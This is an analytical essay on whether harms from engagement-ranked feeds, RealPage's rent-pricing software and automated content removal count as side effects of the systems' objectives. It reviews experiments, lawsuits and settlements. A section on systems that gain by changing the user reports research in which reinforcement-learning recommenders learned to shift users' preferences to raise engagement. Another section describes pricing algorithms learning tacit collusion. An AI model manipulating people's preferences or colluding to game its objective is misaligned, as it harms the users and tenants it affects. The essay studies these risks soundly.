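The degrees are points on a scale from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Piccardi and colleagues calculate that an effect of roughly two degrees equals about three years of the recent growth in American partisan hostility. They had a language model score political posts for eight attitudes, including partisan animosity and support for political violence, and treated a post as hostile if it expressed at least four. Such posts made up about a tenth of a typical feed. Adding roughly 11 a day was enough to lower people's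 ratings on the scale, although the researchers detected no effect on their emotions after the experiment ended.

Gauthier and colleagues found that turning on X's algorithm had no effect on how much people disliked the other party. Their estimate was close to zero and fairly precise. They tested almost exactly what this result and the Twitter audit would together predict, which is that engagement ranking makes the feed more hostile and the hostility makes people dislike the other party more.

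Several differences between the studies could explain the mismatch. Piccardi and colleagues cut exposure to hostile posts by 91%, which is probably far more than the difference in exposure between X's two feeds. They also ran their experiment in the summer before a presidential election, whereas Gauthier and colleagues ran theirs in the summer of 2023. The algorithm may have changed between February 2023, when Milli and colleagues collected their tweets, and Gauthier and colleagues' experiment that summer. Nobody has yet shown every step from engagement ranking to partisan hostility in one experiment.

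Gauthier and colleagues did find a change in opinions. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, about 20% of those who kept it thought the criminal investigations into Donald Trump were unacceptable, compared with 25% of those switched to the algorithmic feed. The switched group also gave more priority to issues such as immigration and crime and had less favorable views of Ukraine's president. Republicans and independents seem to account for most of the change.

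The algorithm's selection of posts is a likely reason. Compared with the chronological feed, it showed about 20% more conservative posts and 27% more posts by political activists, but 58% fewer posts by news organizations. People who switched to it began to follow more conservative activists. They would have kept seeing those activists' posts after going back to the chronological feed, which may be why turning the algorithm off had no effect. If so, the earlier null result on Facebook and Instagram doesn't show that their algorithms had no influence, since people there had already used them for years.

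Another possible explanation for the asymmetry is that participants who had chosen the chronological feed differed from the three-quarters who were already using the algorithm, X's default. Adjusting for age, education and other recorded characteristics didn't remove the asymmetry, but Gauthier and colleagues acknowledge that unrecorded traits, such as a desire for control, could matter.

Even if the effect is real, becoming somewhat more concerned about immigration is an ordinary change of political opinion, not radicalization, and many people would welcome it. According to the 2016 paper, a side effect that everyone likes doesn't need to be avoided, but the paper gives no guidance on side effects that people disagree about.

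Liu and colleagues tested the popular theories about YouTube most directly. In three of their studies, viewers chose up to five videos on gun control or the minimum wage, and the site offered four more after each one. It gave some viewers two from each side, while for others, three of the four matched the side of the video they had just watched. In the fourth study, viewers saw sequences of videos that either became more extreme or stayed at the same level. One-sided recommendations changed what people watched and how long they stayed, but did not substantially change their beliefs. The first video did influence moderates, so the videos could persuade people.

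The one-sided system was more slanted than YouTube's real one, and the study was big enough to detect fairly small average effects, so its result counts against the idea that a few bad recommendations can shift ordinary viewers. But we can't infer much about years of viewing from half an hour. None of these experiments measures a slower influence either. If angry posts get more attention, people may write more of them, making everyone's feed angrier, including the control group's.

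### Do feeds produce extremists?

Recommendations could have an average effect of zero and still radicalize a small number of people. Suppose they radicalized one user in 10,000. An experiment with 8,883 participants would probably include one such person or none, too few for a statistical test to detect. But YouTube has more than 2.1 billion monthly users, so the same rate would mean about 210,000 people. An experiment that deliberately tried to radicalize people would also be unethical. That leaves case histories, which can show how someone was radicalized but usually not whether it would have happened anyway.

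Record 263 describes the case of Caleb Cain, a college dropout from West Virginia profiled in The New York Times' *The Making of a YouTube Radical* (2019). Cain gave the newspaper a log of more than 12,000 videos and 2,500 searches. In late 2014, when he was broke, depressed and looking for help, YouTube recommended a self-help video by Stefan Molyneux, a talk show host who also attacked feminism. Over the next two years Cain moved on to far-right channels, and in 2016 he watched nearly 4,000 videos, more than twice as many as the year before. He never accepted the far right's most extreme views, such as Holocaust denial.

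In 2018, YouTube began recommending left-wing creators who copied the style of the right-wing ones. Cain dismissed them at first but kept watching, and eventually became a public critic of the far right. The same system seems to have helped lead Cain into the far right and back out. This fits badly with Russell's prediction that recommenders make people more extreme because extreme people are easier to predict. It fits better with an objective that takes no account of politics, so that the views a viewer ends up with depend a lot on which creators are good at holding attention at the time.

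Record 89 is harder to assess because its summary makes a stronger claim than the evidence supports. According to the AI Incident Database, a New Zealand government report indicated that YouTube's recommendation algorithm played an important role in radicalizing the man who murdered 51 people at two Christchurch mosques in 2019. The database's only source is WIRED's *The Christchurch shooter and YouTube’s radicalization trap* (2020). That article describes YouTube and other platforms as instrumental and quotes the report's statement that the attacker called YouTube a far more significant source of information and inspiration than extreme right-wing sites.

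The Christchurch Royal Commission of Inquiry, which wrote the report, was more cautious in its overall assessment of the attacker. It found it plausible that extremist material on YouTube and elsewhere contributed to the attack, but found no evidence of "personalised encouragement or the like." It attributed the attack mainly to the man's personality, his political views, the money his father gave him and his isolated life. The assessment doesn't mention a recommendation algorithm. YouTube could have been just as important a source of extremist videos if it had offered only a search box and no recommendations.

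Later research casts doubt on YouTube's importance in radicalizing the Christchurch attacker. Researchers writing in The Conversation (*Christchurch terrorist discussed attacks online a year before carrying them out*) identified years of his anonymous posts on the message board 4chan. By 2015 he was calling for mass violence against people of color, and the researchers conclude that the 4chan community was crucial to his radicalization. The Royal Commission had accepted his claim that he wasn't a frequent commenter on such sites. A new book, *He Told Us*, draws on more than 400 of the posts, according to a review by the World Socialist Web Site (2026).

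4chan doesn't personalize what it shows people, so if the researchers are right, much of this radicalization happened without a recommender. But the posts don't rule out that YouTube also influenced him, since he could have used both at once. According to UTS's *Looking for radical connections*, a New Zealand coroner has ordered an inquiry into the attacker's online activity from 2014 to 2017, which earlier investigations didn't cover. Unless YouTube still has his viewing logs, the inquiry may not establish how he found the videos.

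Practitioners are often more confident than researchers that recommendations radicalize users. Theresa Rajah, who works on preventing online violence, told an Australian royal commission that algorithmic targeting gives users steadily more extreme content (*How hate moves from screen to street*, The Australian Jewish News). Practitioners see cases that surveys miss, so their testimony deserves some weight. But they mostly meet people who became extreme, not the much larger number who got similar recommendations and didn't. The best direct evidence for a steady increase comes from Haroon and colleagues, who used automated accounts to follow YouTube's recommendations. Liu and colleagues describe the increase that Haroon's team found as statistically significant but slight.

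### Systems that gain by changing the user

Russell's worry, that a recommender might gain by changing its users, applies only if the system optimizes for clicks over a long enough period. Suppose a user clicks on 50% of moderate videos and 30% of extreme ones, but after seeing ten extreme videos would click on 70% of them. Over ten videos, the system does better with moderate ones, which get five clicks instead of three. Over 30 videos, moderate ones get 15 clicks, while extreme ones get 17 (three from the first ten and 14 from the next 20), so the system does better by changing the user.

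Evans and Kasirzadeh (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, trained a recommender on a simulated audience for political content. They used reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error to maximize its total reward. The system consistently learned to polarize the simulated users early on, which made its later recommendations succeed more reliably. Carroll and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, also found in simulations that recommenders trained over a long period learned to shift users' preferences. They showed that a model trained on users' past behavior could estimate these shifts before deployment.

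Twitter's published formula is less worrying in this respect because it predicts reactions to one post at a time. But a short-sighted formula may not remove the incentive. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) trained simple systems that were meant to optimize only their immediate results. When an outer process repeatedly selected the versions that performed best, some versions began to influence their future inputs to get better results later. A company does something similar when it tests several versions of a feed and keeps the one that holds users longest, though whether this has the same effect on a real platform is unknown.

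YouTube did adopt reinforcement learning. Researchers at Google Brain wanted to stop viewers from getting bored with videos like those they had already seen, so they built a system to maximize engagement over a longer period. One of them, Minmin Chen, reported at a conference in 2019 that the system had increased views across the site by nearly 1%. According to The New York Times, Chen also told the audience, "We can really lead the users toward a different state."

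That quotation is ambiguous, although it sounds like an admission. In reinforcement learning, a "state" is the system's description of its situation, so a user who has become interested in cooking videos is also in a different state. YouTube confirmed that it used the method but said the purpose was to make recommendations more accurate by offsetting a bias toward popular videos.

I know of no study showing that a deployed recommender has learned to shift users' political preferences to increase engagement. Such a study would have to show that the recommendations changed preferences, that the changed preferences increased engagement, and that the system favored those recommendations for that reason. The experiment on X by Gauthier and colleagues comes closest to showing the first of these. The algorithm changed people's opinions and the accounts they followed, and it increased their engagement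 by 0.14 standard deviations. But the extra engagement may have come from more entertaining posts, with the political change as a by-product.

### What the companies knew

YouTube doesn't appear to have set out to promote extremism. In 2012 it gave more weight to watch time because creators were using misleading titles and images to get clicks. Current and former employees told The New York Times that executives in those years were obsessed with engagement and rarely considered whether the algorithms were spreading extreme content. On that account, the early harm was unintended and unexpected, but not expecting it is a weak excuse because the executives rarely considered the possibility.

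By 2019 YouTube knew about the allegation that its algorithm led people to more extreme videos, and it was reducing recommendations of borderline ones. It denied the allegation. Its officials told The New York Times that internal tests had found the opposite, but declined to share the data. The later experiments with bots are broadly consistent with the officials' claim, at least for the period after YouTube reduced those recommendations.

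Facebook's own researchers warned it more explicitly. *Facebook Executives Shut Down Efforts to Make the Site Less Divisive*, a 2020 Wall Street Journal article, describes an internal 2016 presentation in which researchers attributed 64% of all extremist group joins to Facebook's recommendation tools. A 2018 slide read, "Our algorithms exploit the human brain's attraction to divisiveness." According to the newspaper, executives weakened or blocked many of the proposed remedies.

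These documents are stronger evidence of what the company knew than of whether its recommendations radicalized people. The 64% figure describes how people came to join the groups. Some would have found a similar group by searching, and joining one doesn't show that a person's beliefs changed. Still, anyone who saw the presentation had reason to expect that recommending groups would bring more people into extremist ones.

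Courts have said little about whether recommendations radicalize people. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), relatives of a man killed in an Islamic State attack argued that Twitter, Facebook and Google had helped the group by recommending its content. The US Supreme Court ruled against them, finding that the companies hadn't knowingly assisted the attack. The justices described the algorithms as agnostic about content, matching any material with the users most likely to view it. That description closely resembles the "indifference" in the 2016 account of side effects, though the Court was deciding only whether the companies had aided terrorism.

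The 2026 California verdict against Meta and YouTube was about addiction, so it doesn't establish that either company's recommendations made anyone an extremist, or that the companies expected that to happen.

### How well the four conditions fit

Omission is the condition that these harms meet most easily. Twitter's published formula had no term for extremism or hostility between parties, and watch time doesn't measure either. The formula's terms for complaints weaken this point only a little, since a reader who enjoys an insult won't report it. Omission is less clear for YouTube after 2019, because a system that deliberately ranks borderline videos lower takes some account of extremism, even if the adjustment happens outside the main objective.

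Whether optimizing for engagement causes the harm depends on which harm we mean. There is good evidence that it increases exposure to hostile posts on Twitter, and the chronological feed is about as natural a "do nothing" baseline as a platform can offer. The 2026 results from X are a reason to take an effect on attitudes more seriously than the earlier null results suggested, but the opinions that changed were about policy and current events, and hostility between parties didn't increase. The case for radicalization is weak. Cain's story is suggestive, but the Christchurch record goes beyond what the Royal Commission found, and the best recent studies of YouTube point to viewers' own preferences as the explanation.

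How much a platform gains from hostility also matters, because a side effect should come from pursuing the objective. Piccardi and colleagues found no significant change in time spent, likes or reposts when they moved hostile posts up or down, and hostile political posts got no more engagement than moderate political ones. Most of the differences went in the expected direction, so the study may have missed a small effect. A small gain would be enough for a side effect, as in the vase example, where the robot breaks the vase to save two seconds.

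Whether the harm was unintended depends on the company and the year. YouTube's early recommendations can pass even the stricter test, that nobody expected the harm. Facebook's group recommendations probably can't pass it after 2016, but they can pass the weaker test, that nobody wanted the harm, because nothing in the documents suggests that executives wanted people to join extremist groups.

Nobody has tested on a real feed whether the harm persists as predictions improve. In the example with the dog and the insult, more accurate predictions wouldn't help, because people do reply to the insult. But a better model would stop occasionally recommending extremist videos to people with no interest in them. The recommendations that remained would be the ones viewers want, and for those it is hardest to show that the recommender, not the viewer, was responsible.

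## Rent-setting software: is a higher rent outside the objective or the point of it?

RealPage sells landlords software that recommends rents, and the company promises them that it will increase their revenue. Most of that revenue is rent, so a higher rent is closer to the purpose of the software than to a side effect. Some related harms, such as tenants having to move out, are better described as side effects.

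RealPage has offered three programs. YieldStar was its main product for years, and AI Revenue Management (AIRM) succeeded it in 2020. Lease Rent Options (LRO) was YieldStar's main competitor until RealPage bought it in 2017. *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals* (Calder-Wang and Kim, 2026) uses RealPage's disclosures to estimate that the programs covered about 4.2 million apartments in 2023, roughly a tenth of rentals in US metropolitan areas.

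### From leases to a daily price

The fullest public account of the software is the amended complaint from the federal antitrust case, printed in the Justice Department's *United States of America et al. v. RealPage, Inc. et al* (2025). It quotes RealPage's internal documents and employees, but RealPage's opponents wrote it and its claims have not been tested at trial, so the details below are allegations.

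Landlords who use YieldStar or AIRM agree to share the details of every lease, including the rent after discounts, and RealPage updates the data each night. Landlords who use some of its other products share similar data, which brings the total to more than 16 million apartments. The software then sets a price in roughly these steps:

1. Three or four times a year, RealPage trains AIRM's models of supply and demand on millions of leases from many landlords. Clients across the country share the results. (YieldStar skips this step.)
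2. For each building, the software picks out competitors, usually nearby, with similar apartments and finds the lowest and highest rents their tenants actually pay.
3. Every night, it forecasts vacancies and applications and checks whether the building is filling up as planned.
4. If it isn't, or if competitors' rents have moved, the software estimates how many leases the building would gain or lose at each price, and recommends a new one.
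5. After a manager sets the price for a type of apartment, the software adjusts it for each unit and length of lease. It charges more for leases that would end when many others do, but never less for leases that end at a quiet time.

LRO's users, by contrast, typed in competitors' rents each week, which they got from public websites or sometimes from the competitors themselves. Its developer, Donald Davidoff, told the nonprofit newsroom ProPublica, which investigated RealPage in 2022, that he had relied on public data to head off concerns about collusion.

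According to the Justice Department, RealPage also added rules to YieldStar and AIRM that override the calculation, nearly always upward. The lowest competing rent is a hard floor for recommendations, while the highest is only a soft ceiling. If the model predicts that a building will miss its target occupancy, a rule called revenue protection lowers the target instead of the rent. A RealPage data scientist wrote of this rule that "the model really wants to reduce rent but is prevented from doing so." Another rule is called the "governor." Suppose an apartment has recently rented for an average of $1,500. If the model calculates that $1,540 is now the best price and would bring in more than yesterday, the software recommends $1,540. If demand weakens and the best price is $1,460, the software recommends $1,500.

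An engineer might add such rules to keep the software from overreacting to a bad week. But the Justice Department alleges that the rules can hold a rent above what the model calculates is best for that landlord. That makes more sense if the aim is to stop landlords from undercutting each other. Either way, somebody wrote the rules deliberately, so their effect on rents isn't an oversight like the vase.

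### Who sets the rent?

Amodei and colleagues expected software that only makes recommendations to do relatively little harm, and RealPage stresses that landlords can reject its prices. Each morning a property manager can accept the recommended rent, keep the previous day's rent or enter a different one.

The Justice Department alleges that RealPage made its recommendations hard to reject. A manager can accept many recommendations at once but must justify each refusal in writing. A RealPage advisor reviews the reasons and can take a disagreement to the manager's supervisor. Landlords can also let the software accept its own recommendations, by default for changes of up to 3% a day and 8% a week. At the weekly limit, a rent of $1,500 could rise to $1,620 in a week without anyone approving it.

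Former employees told ProPublica that landlords adopted as many as 90% of the recommendations. The Justice Department gives a lower figure. For new leases between January 2017 and June 2023, the final price was within 1% of the recommendation 40% to 50% of the time, within 2.5% nearly 60% of the time, and within 5% more than 85% of the time. These figures don't measure the software's influence very well, since a manager who ignored it might also end up within 5% of its recommendation by starting from yesterday's rent. But they suggest human review was often light.

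### Rent counts in the score's favor

Outsiders don't have the exact objective function. RealPage's statements to investors and clients suggest that it is close to revenue, which is rent multiplied by the number of occupied apartments. In 2017 Steve Winn, then the chief executive, described a landlord that had aimed to keep 97% or 98% of its apartments full. With YieldStar, it kept 95% full and took in 3% to 4% more revenue, according to ProPublica. If nothing else changed, its average rent must have risen by 5% to 7%.

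Rent is in the objective with a positive sign, so each extra dollar a tenant pays raises the score by a dollar. Under the omission condition, broken vases don't count as a side effect if the robot earns points for breaking them, and higher rents seem to be excluded for the same reason.

The objective includes the tenant's payment but leaves out the tenant's welfare, so one could argue that a higher rent is still a negative side effect. But the same is true of any price that a seller sets to make money. By that standard, a baker who raised the price of bread would be causing a negative side effect, and the term would no longer identify a design flaw.

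Displacement of tenants is a better candidate for a side effect than higher rent. Camden Property Trust, a large landlord whose software became the basis of YieldStar, saw tenant turnover rise by about 15 percentage points in 2006, after it adopted the program, while revenue grew by 7.4%. Its chief executive, Ric Campo, told a trade publication a few years later that "driving revenue and pushing people out" had added $10 million in income. In 2022 he told ProPublica that the quote "sounds awful" and doesn't reflect how he or the company sees renters. A revenue objective includes the rent lost while an apartment is empty, but not the departing tenant's moving costs or longer commute.

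Camden would presumably have earned at least as much if those tenants had stayed and paid the higher rent. Their leaving was therefore a by-product of the increase, much like the vase broken by taking the short route. Without a comparison group, though, we can't tell how much of the extra turnover the software caused.

The omission was also partly deliberate. Jeffrey Roper, one of YieldStar's main developers, told ProPublica that leasing agents were often peers of the people they rented to and hesitated to push rents up. "We said there's way too much empathy going on here," he said, and gave this as one reason for moving pricing off-site. The agents' empathy had given tenants some informal protection, and Roper's team knew about that empathy when they designed a system that would bypass it.

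### Whose profit?

A revenue formula also has no term for lost competition, but whether that counts as an omission depends on whose revenue the software maximizes.

Suppose two landlords own similar buildings and have no costs. If one charges p and the other charges r, the first rents out 10 − 2p + r apartments and earns p(10 − 2p + r). The first landlord's profit is highest when p is (10 + r)/4. If both landlords set their rents this way, they both end up charging 3.33. If instead one program sets both rents to maximize their combined profit, it charges 5. At a common rent p, each landlord rents out 10 − p apartments and earns p(10 − p), which is highest when p is 5.

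| | Rent | Apartments let | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate pricing, each landlord | 3.33 | 6.67 | 22.2 |
| Joint pricing, each landlord | 5 | 5 | 25 |
| One undercuts: the undercutter | 3.75 | 7.5 | 28.1 |
| One undercuts: the other landlord | 5 | 3.75 | 18.8 |

Neither objective includes tenants' interests, yet rents are 50% higher under joint pricing because the joint objective includes the other landlord's profit. A landlord who prices alone ignores the harm that a low rent does to the rival, and tenants benefit from that omission. Adding the rival's profit to the objective makes tenants worse off. This is nearly the reverse of the vase example, where the harm comes from what the objective leaves out.

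Joint pricing costs tenants 19.4 in total. Tenants of the ten apartments still let pay 16.7 in extra rent, and the other 2.8 is the loss to people who would have rented at 3.33 but don't at 5. (The figures don't add up exactly because of rounding.) The landlords together gain only 5.6, because they lose 11.1 in rent on apartments that are now empty. The objective includes the extra rent as a gain but omits the loss to people who no longer rent.

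The last two rows of the table show why joint pricing is hard to maintain. If one landlord charges 5, the other can earn more by undercutting. If the allegations are true, RealPage could have limited this undercutting by reviewing landlords' refusals of its recommended rents and advising them to eliminate "concessions" such as a free month's rent. According to the Justice Department, a RealPage vice president said that if enough landlords used the software, they would "likely move in unison versus against each other." In *AAI Tunney Act Comments United States v. RealPage* (2026), the American Antitrust Institute reads the complaint as describing an "algorithmic cartel manager."

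In a 2017 talk that ProPublica quotes, Maureen Ohlhausen, then acting chair of the Federal Trade Commission, suggested testing such cases by replacing the word "algorithm" with "a guy named Bob." If Bob collected confidential plans from every landlord and told each of them what to charge, nobody would call the higher rents an accident of his narrow objective.

It remains unclear whether RealPage's software pursued joint profit. The software estimates how demand responds to price, but Calder-Wang and Kim point out that outsiders don't know which demand it uses. It could be the demand facing one building, which loses tenants to its neighbors when it raises the rent, or the demand facing all the software's users together. They estimate that a typical building loses about 3.3% of its tenants if it alone raises its rent by 1%, but only about 1.3% if all the professionally managed buildings in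 their data do the same.

### How much did rents rise?

Calder-Wang and Kim tried to infer the answer from rents and occupancy. They had yearly figures for 2005 to 2019 from the 50 largest metropolitan markets, covering 37,216 buildings by 2019. They used surveys, press releases and social media to work out which management companies had adopted which software.

They first compared landlords who used the software with those who didn't, in the same city and price range. During the 2008–2010 recession, users charged lower rents and kept more apartments full. In the recovery of 2014 to 2016, they charged higher rents and had more vacancies. The first result is good evidence that the software reacted faster to the market, because landlords who were only colluding would have kept rents up. It also supports RealPage's claim that the software lowers rents when demand drops, and fits poorly with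 the allegation that it resists cuts in weak markets. But the data end before AIRM came out, and many of the examples in the complaint are more recent.

In neighborhoods where more buildings used the same program, its users charged higher rents and had more empty apartments. Faster reactions alone can't explain that combination, but higher costs in those neighborhoods could.

To separate the two explanations, Calder-Wang and Kim built a model of renters' choices in ten cities. In the model, each owner gives the profits of others on the same software a weight τ, where 0 means separate pricing and 1 means joint pricing. (In the two-landlord example, the rent would be 10/(3 − τ), or 4 when τ is one half.) They then tested whether separate or joint pricing fit the data better. For 2009 to 2017, joint pricing fit better among YieldStar's users and among LRO's users, but not between the two groups.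 After the 2017 merger, the test couldn't clearly distinguish full joint pricing from separate pricing.

The estimated difference averaged $25 a month per apartment in 2019. Across 4.2 million apartments, that comes to $1.26 billion a year, somewhat less than the $1.5 billion in the paper.

The result for LRO is puzzling because most of its users supplied their own information about competitors. If pooled private data had aligned rents, those users should have looked more competitive. Perhaps landlords coordinated in other ways. The complaint describes managers swapping rents and plans by phone, email and video. Or the test may have detected something other than coordination. Calder-Wang and Kim didn't have access to the algorithms, and they say they measured prices consistent with maximizing joint profit, not an agreement to fix prices.

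*The Cost of Anticompetitive Pricing Algorithms in Rental Housing* (2024), from the Biden White House's Council of Economic Advisers, tried to isolate the cost of coordination and left out any benefit from better pricing. It put the cost at $70 a month for each apartment in a building that uses the software, and at more than $3.8 billion in 2023, according to the NLIHC's *White House Council of Economic Advisors Releases Analysis of Costs*, a summary by a housing advocacy group. The calculation assumes that landlords coordinated, so it isn't independent evidence that they did. The council's *Appendix for CEA Issue Brief* (2024) shows that it also depended on estimates of renters' sensitivity to price from an earlier version of Calder-Wang and Kim's paper, which they have since revised considerably.

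Majidzadeh, Davies and colleagues (2025), in *Investigation of Alleged ‘Algorithmic Collusion’ In Rental Housing*, matched 5,089 buildings linked to RealPage with similar buildings that weren't. Monthly rents were $0.23 per square foot higher in the RealPage buildings, or $207 for a 900-square-foot apartment. This difference is so far above $25 that it probably reflects better buildings as well as the software. They also found no consistent evidence that rents rose faster after the 2017 merger in cities where RealPage had a large market share. Calder-Wang and Kim didn't find a merger effect either, but they argue that RealPage kept the two programs separate for years. If so, rent changes after the merger are weak evidence about coordination.

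Shared data can also raise rents without collusion. Calder-Wang, Igami and colleagues note in *Information Sharing vs. Collusive Coordination* (2026) that better information can change prices even when every landlord still competes. Froeb, Tschantz and Sokol argue in an article published by PYMNTS that landlords gain less from coordinating when buildings are nearly full, because a full building can't take in tenants who leave a competitor over a rent increase. They think this could explain why the $25 estimate is so small.

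The landlords' main defense, which Campo gave to ProPublica, is that a housing shortage drives rents, not software. A shortage surely explains much of the general rise, since the software covers only about a tenth of rentals. But a shortage affects every landlord in a neighborhood, so it can't easily explain why those using the same software would price as if they shared their profits.

RealPage has described its software's effect on rents differently to different audiences. When the company settled with the government in 2025, its lawyer said its use of data had led to "lower rents, less vacancies," ProPublica reported. Four years earlier, at a conference, a RealPage vice president mentioned that rents had risen by as much as 14.5% and asked a colleague how much the software had contributed. "I think it's driving it, quite honestly," the colleague replied. Neither was a neutral witness,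 since the lawyer was defending the company and the colleague was promoting its product.

### Collusion that software learns by itself

The side-effect label fits better when pricing programs learn to collude without anyone asking them to. The two landlords' programs could learn this if each maximized its own landlord's profit over many months. Suppose both landlords charge 5 and one cuts its rent to 3.75. The undercutter earns an extra 3.1 in the first month. But if the other responds and both end up at 3.33, the undercutter earns 2.8 less in every later month, and by the third month it is worse off overall. A program that maximizes profit over enough months can learn from this not to undercut.

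In simulations by Calvano and colleagues (2020), forward-looking algorithms learned to charge more than the competitive price without communicating, according to Majidzadeh and colleagues. Evidence from German fuel stations suggests that this may also happen in practice, which some economists had doubted. Assad, Clark, Ershov and Xu (2024) found that prices rose after stations adopted algorithmic pricing in markets with two competitors, but not where a station had no competitors, as Calder-Wang and Kim report. If the software had only been better at finding the most profitable price, the stations without competitors should have gained too.

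Here each company's objective includes only its own profit, and the loss of competition is an unplanned result of pursuing it. More training might well make the collusion more reliable. The case still only partly matches the vase example, because the program scores well by keeping the price high, just as Russell's recommender scores well by changing the user.

In the complaint against RealPage, machine learning is used to estimate supply and demand, and the alleged coordination comes from pooled data, deliberate rules and conversations between landlords. Nothing in the complaint suggests that the software discovered collusion by itself.

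### Settlements and bans

Dozens of tenants sued after ProPublica's 2022 investigation. The Justice Department sued in August 2024 and added six large landlords to its case in January 2025. Renters in Canada have made similar allegations about YieldStar, and the AI Incident Database records them separately from the American case, as *Incident 894*. One landlord there, GWL Realty Advisors, reportedly stopped using the program in October 2024 after an internal review.

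RealPage and the Justice Department proposed a settlement in November 2025. According to the Justice Department, it would require RealPage to:

- stop using competitors' private data when its software calculates a rent;
- train its models only on private data that is at least 12 months old;
- not model local differences in the market below the level of a whole state;
- remove or redesign features that limited price cuts or aligned competitors' prices.

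The "governor" would have to treat increases and decreases alike, according to the law firm Reed Smith's *Algorithmic pricing under pressure*. Reuters' *Realpage agrees to limit data collecting to settle DOJ rental price fixing* (2025) reports that a monitor would oversee the company for three years. The proposed settlement needed a court's approval and, according to Baker McKenzie's *United States DOJ settles RealPage case* (2025), included no fine or finding of wrongdoing. These terms limit the software's information about competitors but leave each landlord free to maximize revenue.

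A federal court in Tennessee approved settlements in the renters' class action in October 2026, according to *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters* (Strupp, 2026). The settlements total $359,925,000 and cover people who rented in buildings licensed for the software between October 2018 and November 2025. That is less than a third of what Calder-Wang and Kim's $25 a month would add up to in one year. The settling defendants are landlords and property managers, not RealPage. They deny all wrongdoing, and the court had not decided who was right when they settled, according to the official settlement website, *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation (No. II)* (Angeion Group).

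Some governments have gone further than the settlements. San Francisco, Philadelphia and Providence have banned rent-pricing algorithms, according to the Warrington College of Business' *Data Debate*. Berkeley also passed a ban, and RealPage sued the city in April 2025, arguing that the ban violated its free speech rights. That month, Washington State sued RealPage and nine landlords, according to the OECD's *RealPage's AI Rent-Pricing Algorithm Triggers Antitrust Lawsuits and Legal Pushback*.

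### How well the four conditions fit

Higher rents fail the omission condition more clearly than any other, because they raise the software's score and so aren't left out of its objective. Tenant displacement mostly meets the condition. Lost competition meets it only if the software maximized each landlord's profit separately, and Calder-Wang and Kim's test suggests that prices before 2018 didn't match what separate maximization would produce.

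The software more likely than not caused a modest increase in rents. Without it, though, landlords would have set rents by hand, and many were already phoning competitors to ask what they charged. RealPage told ProPublica that such phone surveys could lead to anti-competitive behavior, so part of the harm might have happened anyway.

The higher rents also fail the test of being unintended. Landlords bought the software to earn more, and RealPage advertised that it could help them beat the market by 3% to 7%. This agrees with the "intentional" label on record 376, at least for the rents. It is harder to say whether anyone intended to weaken competition, since the companies deny it and the settlements didn't resolve it. But RealPage almost certainly knew of the risk. In the 1980s Roper worked on pricing at Alaska Airlines, one of eight airlines that later settled with the government over their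 use of shared fare software. He told ProPublica that he and the others had "no idea" of the antitrust implications at the time, and that he was careful to avoid collusion when he built YieldStar.

Displacement counts as a side effect if a side effect only has to be unintended. If it must also be unexpected, displacement counts only for the earliest users, because other landlords had reason to expect the same turnover once Campo had described it in a trade publication.

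Whether better learning would reduce the harm depends on whose profit the software maximizes. For a landlord pricing alone, a more accurate model would sometimes recommend a lower rent, as the software seems to have done during the recession. If the software maximizes the combined profit of a group of landlords, better estimates would only bring rents closer to the level most profitable for the group.

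## Wrongful content removal: classifier error or a cost nobody counted?

Platforms remove innocent posts partly because their software misclassifies them, and partly because the platforms accept such mistakes to catch more violations. YouTube openly made that choice in 2020, and Meta made a similar one in 2023. In both cases, the companies considered the harm of wrongful removals but gave it less weight than usual. They seem to account poorly for how much more harmful some wrongful removals are than others, such as removing an evacuation notice rather than a joke.

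### From a score to a removal

Automated moderation works in roughly these steps:

1. A classifier trained on labeled examples estimates the probability that a post breaks one of the platform's rules.
2. If the estimate is above a threshold, the software removes the post. Less certain cases may go to a human reviewer.
3. The removal may add a strike to the user's account, and enough strikes lead to a ban.
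4. The user can appeal, and a person or another program then looks at the post again.

Meta's classifiers also factor in how severe the suspected violation is and how widely the post is spreading, according to the Oversight Board's *Content Moderation in a New Era for AI and Automation*. The board, a group of 21 human rights experts, reviews Meta's decisions.

Other software removes copies of images that reviewers have already banned, without making any estimate of its own. A reviewer once wrongly added a cartoon about police violence in Colombia to the list of banned images, and the software removed it wherever it appeared. Of the 215 users who appealed, 98% won, but the cartoon stayed on the list until the Oversight Board took up the case.

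### Where to set the threshold

Suppose a post has a probability p of breaking a rule. Let C_FP be the cost of a wrongful removal (a false positive) and C_FN the cost of a missed violation (a false negative). Removing the post has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_FP, because it may be innocent. Leaving it up has an expected cost of p × C_FN. Removal is the cheaper choice when

p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN).

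If a wrongful removal does 1 unit of harm and a missed violation does 9, the platform should remove any post with more than a 0.1 probability of being a violation, even if the post is probably innocent. If the platform counts the harm of a wrongful removal as only 0.1, that threshold falls to about 0.01. As the harm it counts approaches zero, almost any suspicion justifies removal.

The formula can also be used to infer from a threshold how a company weighs the two kinds of error. Meta normally hid comments as hateful only when its software was 80% certain that they broke the rules, according to a December 2023 letter from the office of US Senator Warren, which cites The Wall Street Journal. After Hamas attacked Israel on October 7, 2023, Meta lowered the threshold to 40% in part of the Middle East, and then to 25% in the Palestinian territories. If Meta's thresholds follow this formula,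 it first treated hiding an innocent comment as four times as bad as missing a hateful one, then as two-thirds as bad at 40% and one-third as bad at 25%.

According to Ynetnews' *Meta struggles to police rules amid Israel-Gaza war*, a Meta spokesperson said the threshold was 25% because more of the comments from Palestinians broke the rules. In the formula, more frequent violations should already show up as higher scores, so they aren't a reason to lower the threshold. There would be a reason to lower it if the classifier was underestimating violations in that region. Meta might also have thought that each missed comment did more harm there, which would be another reason.

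### Why most removals can be wrong

Violations are rare, so even a classifier that seems accurate can be wrong about most of what it removes. Suppose users publish 1,000,000 posts, of which 5,000 break a rule. The classifier catches 95% of the violations and wrongly flags 1% of the other posts.

| | Removed | Left up |
|---|---|---|
| Violating posts | 4,750 | 250 |
| Innocent posts | 9,950 | 985,050 |

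More than two-thirds of the removed posts are innocent. For nine in ten removals to be correct, the classifier would have to wrongly flag no more than about one innocent post in 1,900.

A platform might still want to use the first classifier. With costs of 1 and 9, its mistakes total 12,200, compared with 45,000 for removing nothing. But if the two kinds of mistake are equally bad, the totals are 10,200 and 5,000. Whether the classifier is better than removing nothing therefore depends on how much a wrongful removal matters.

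### Three sources of over-enforcement

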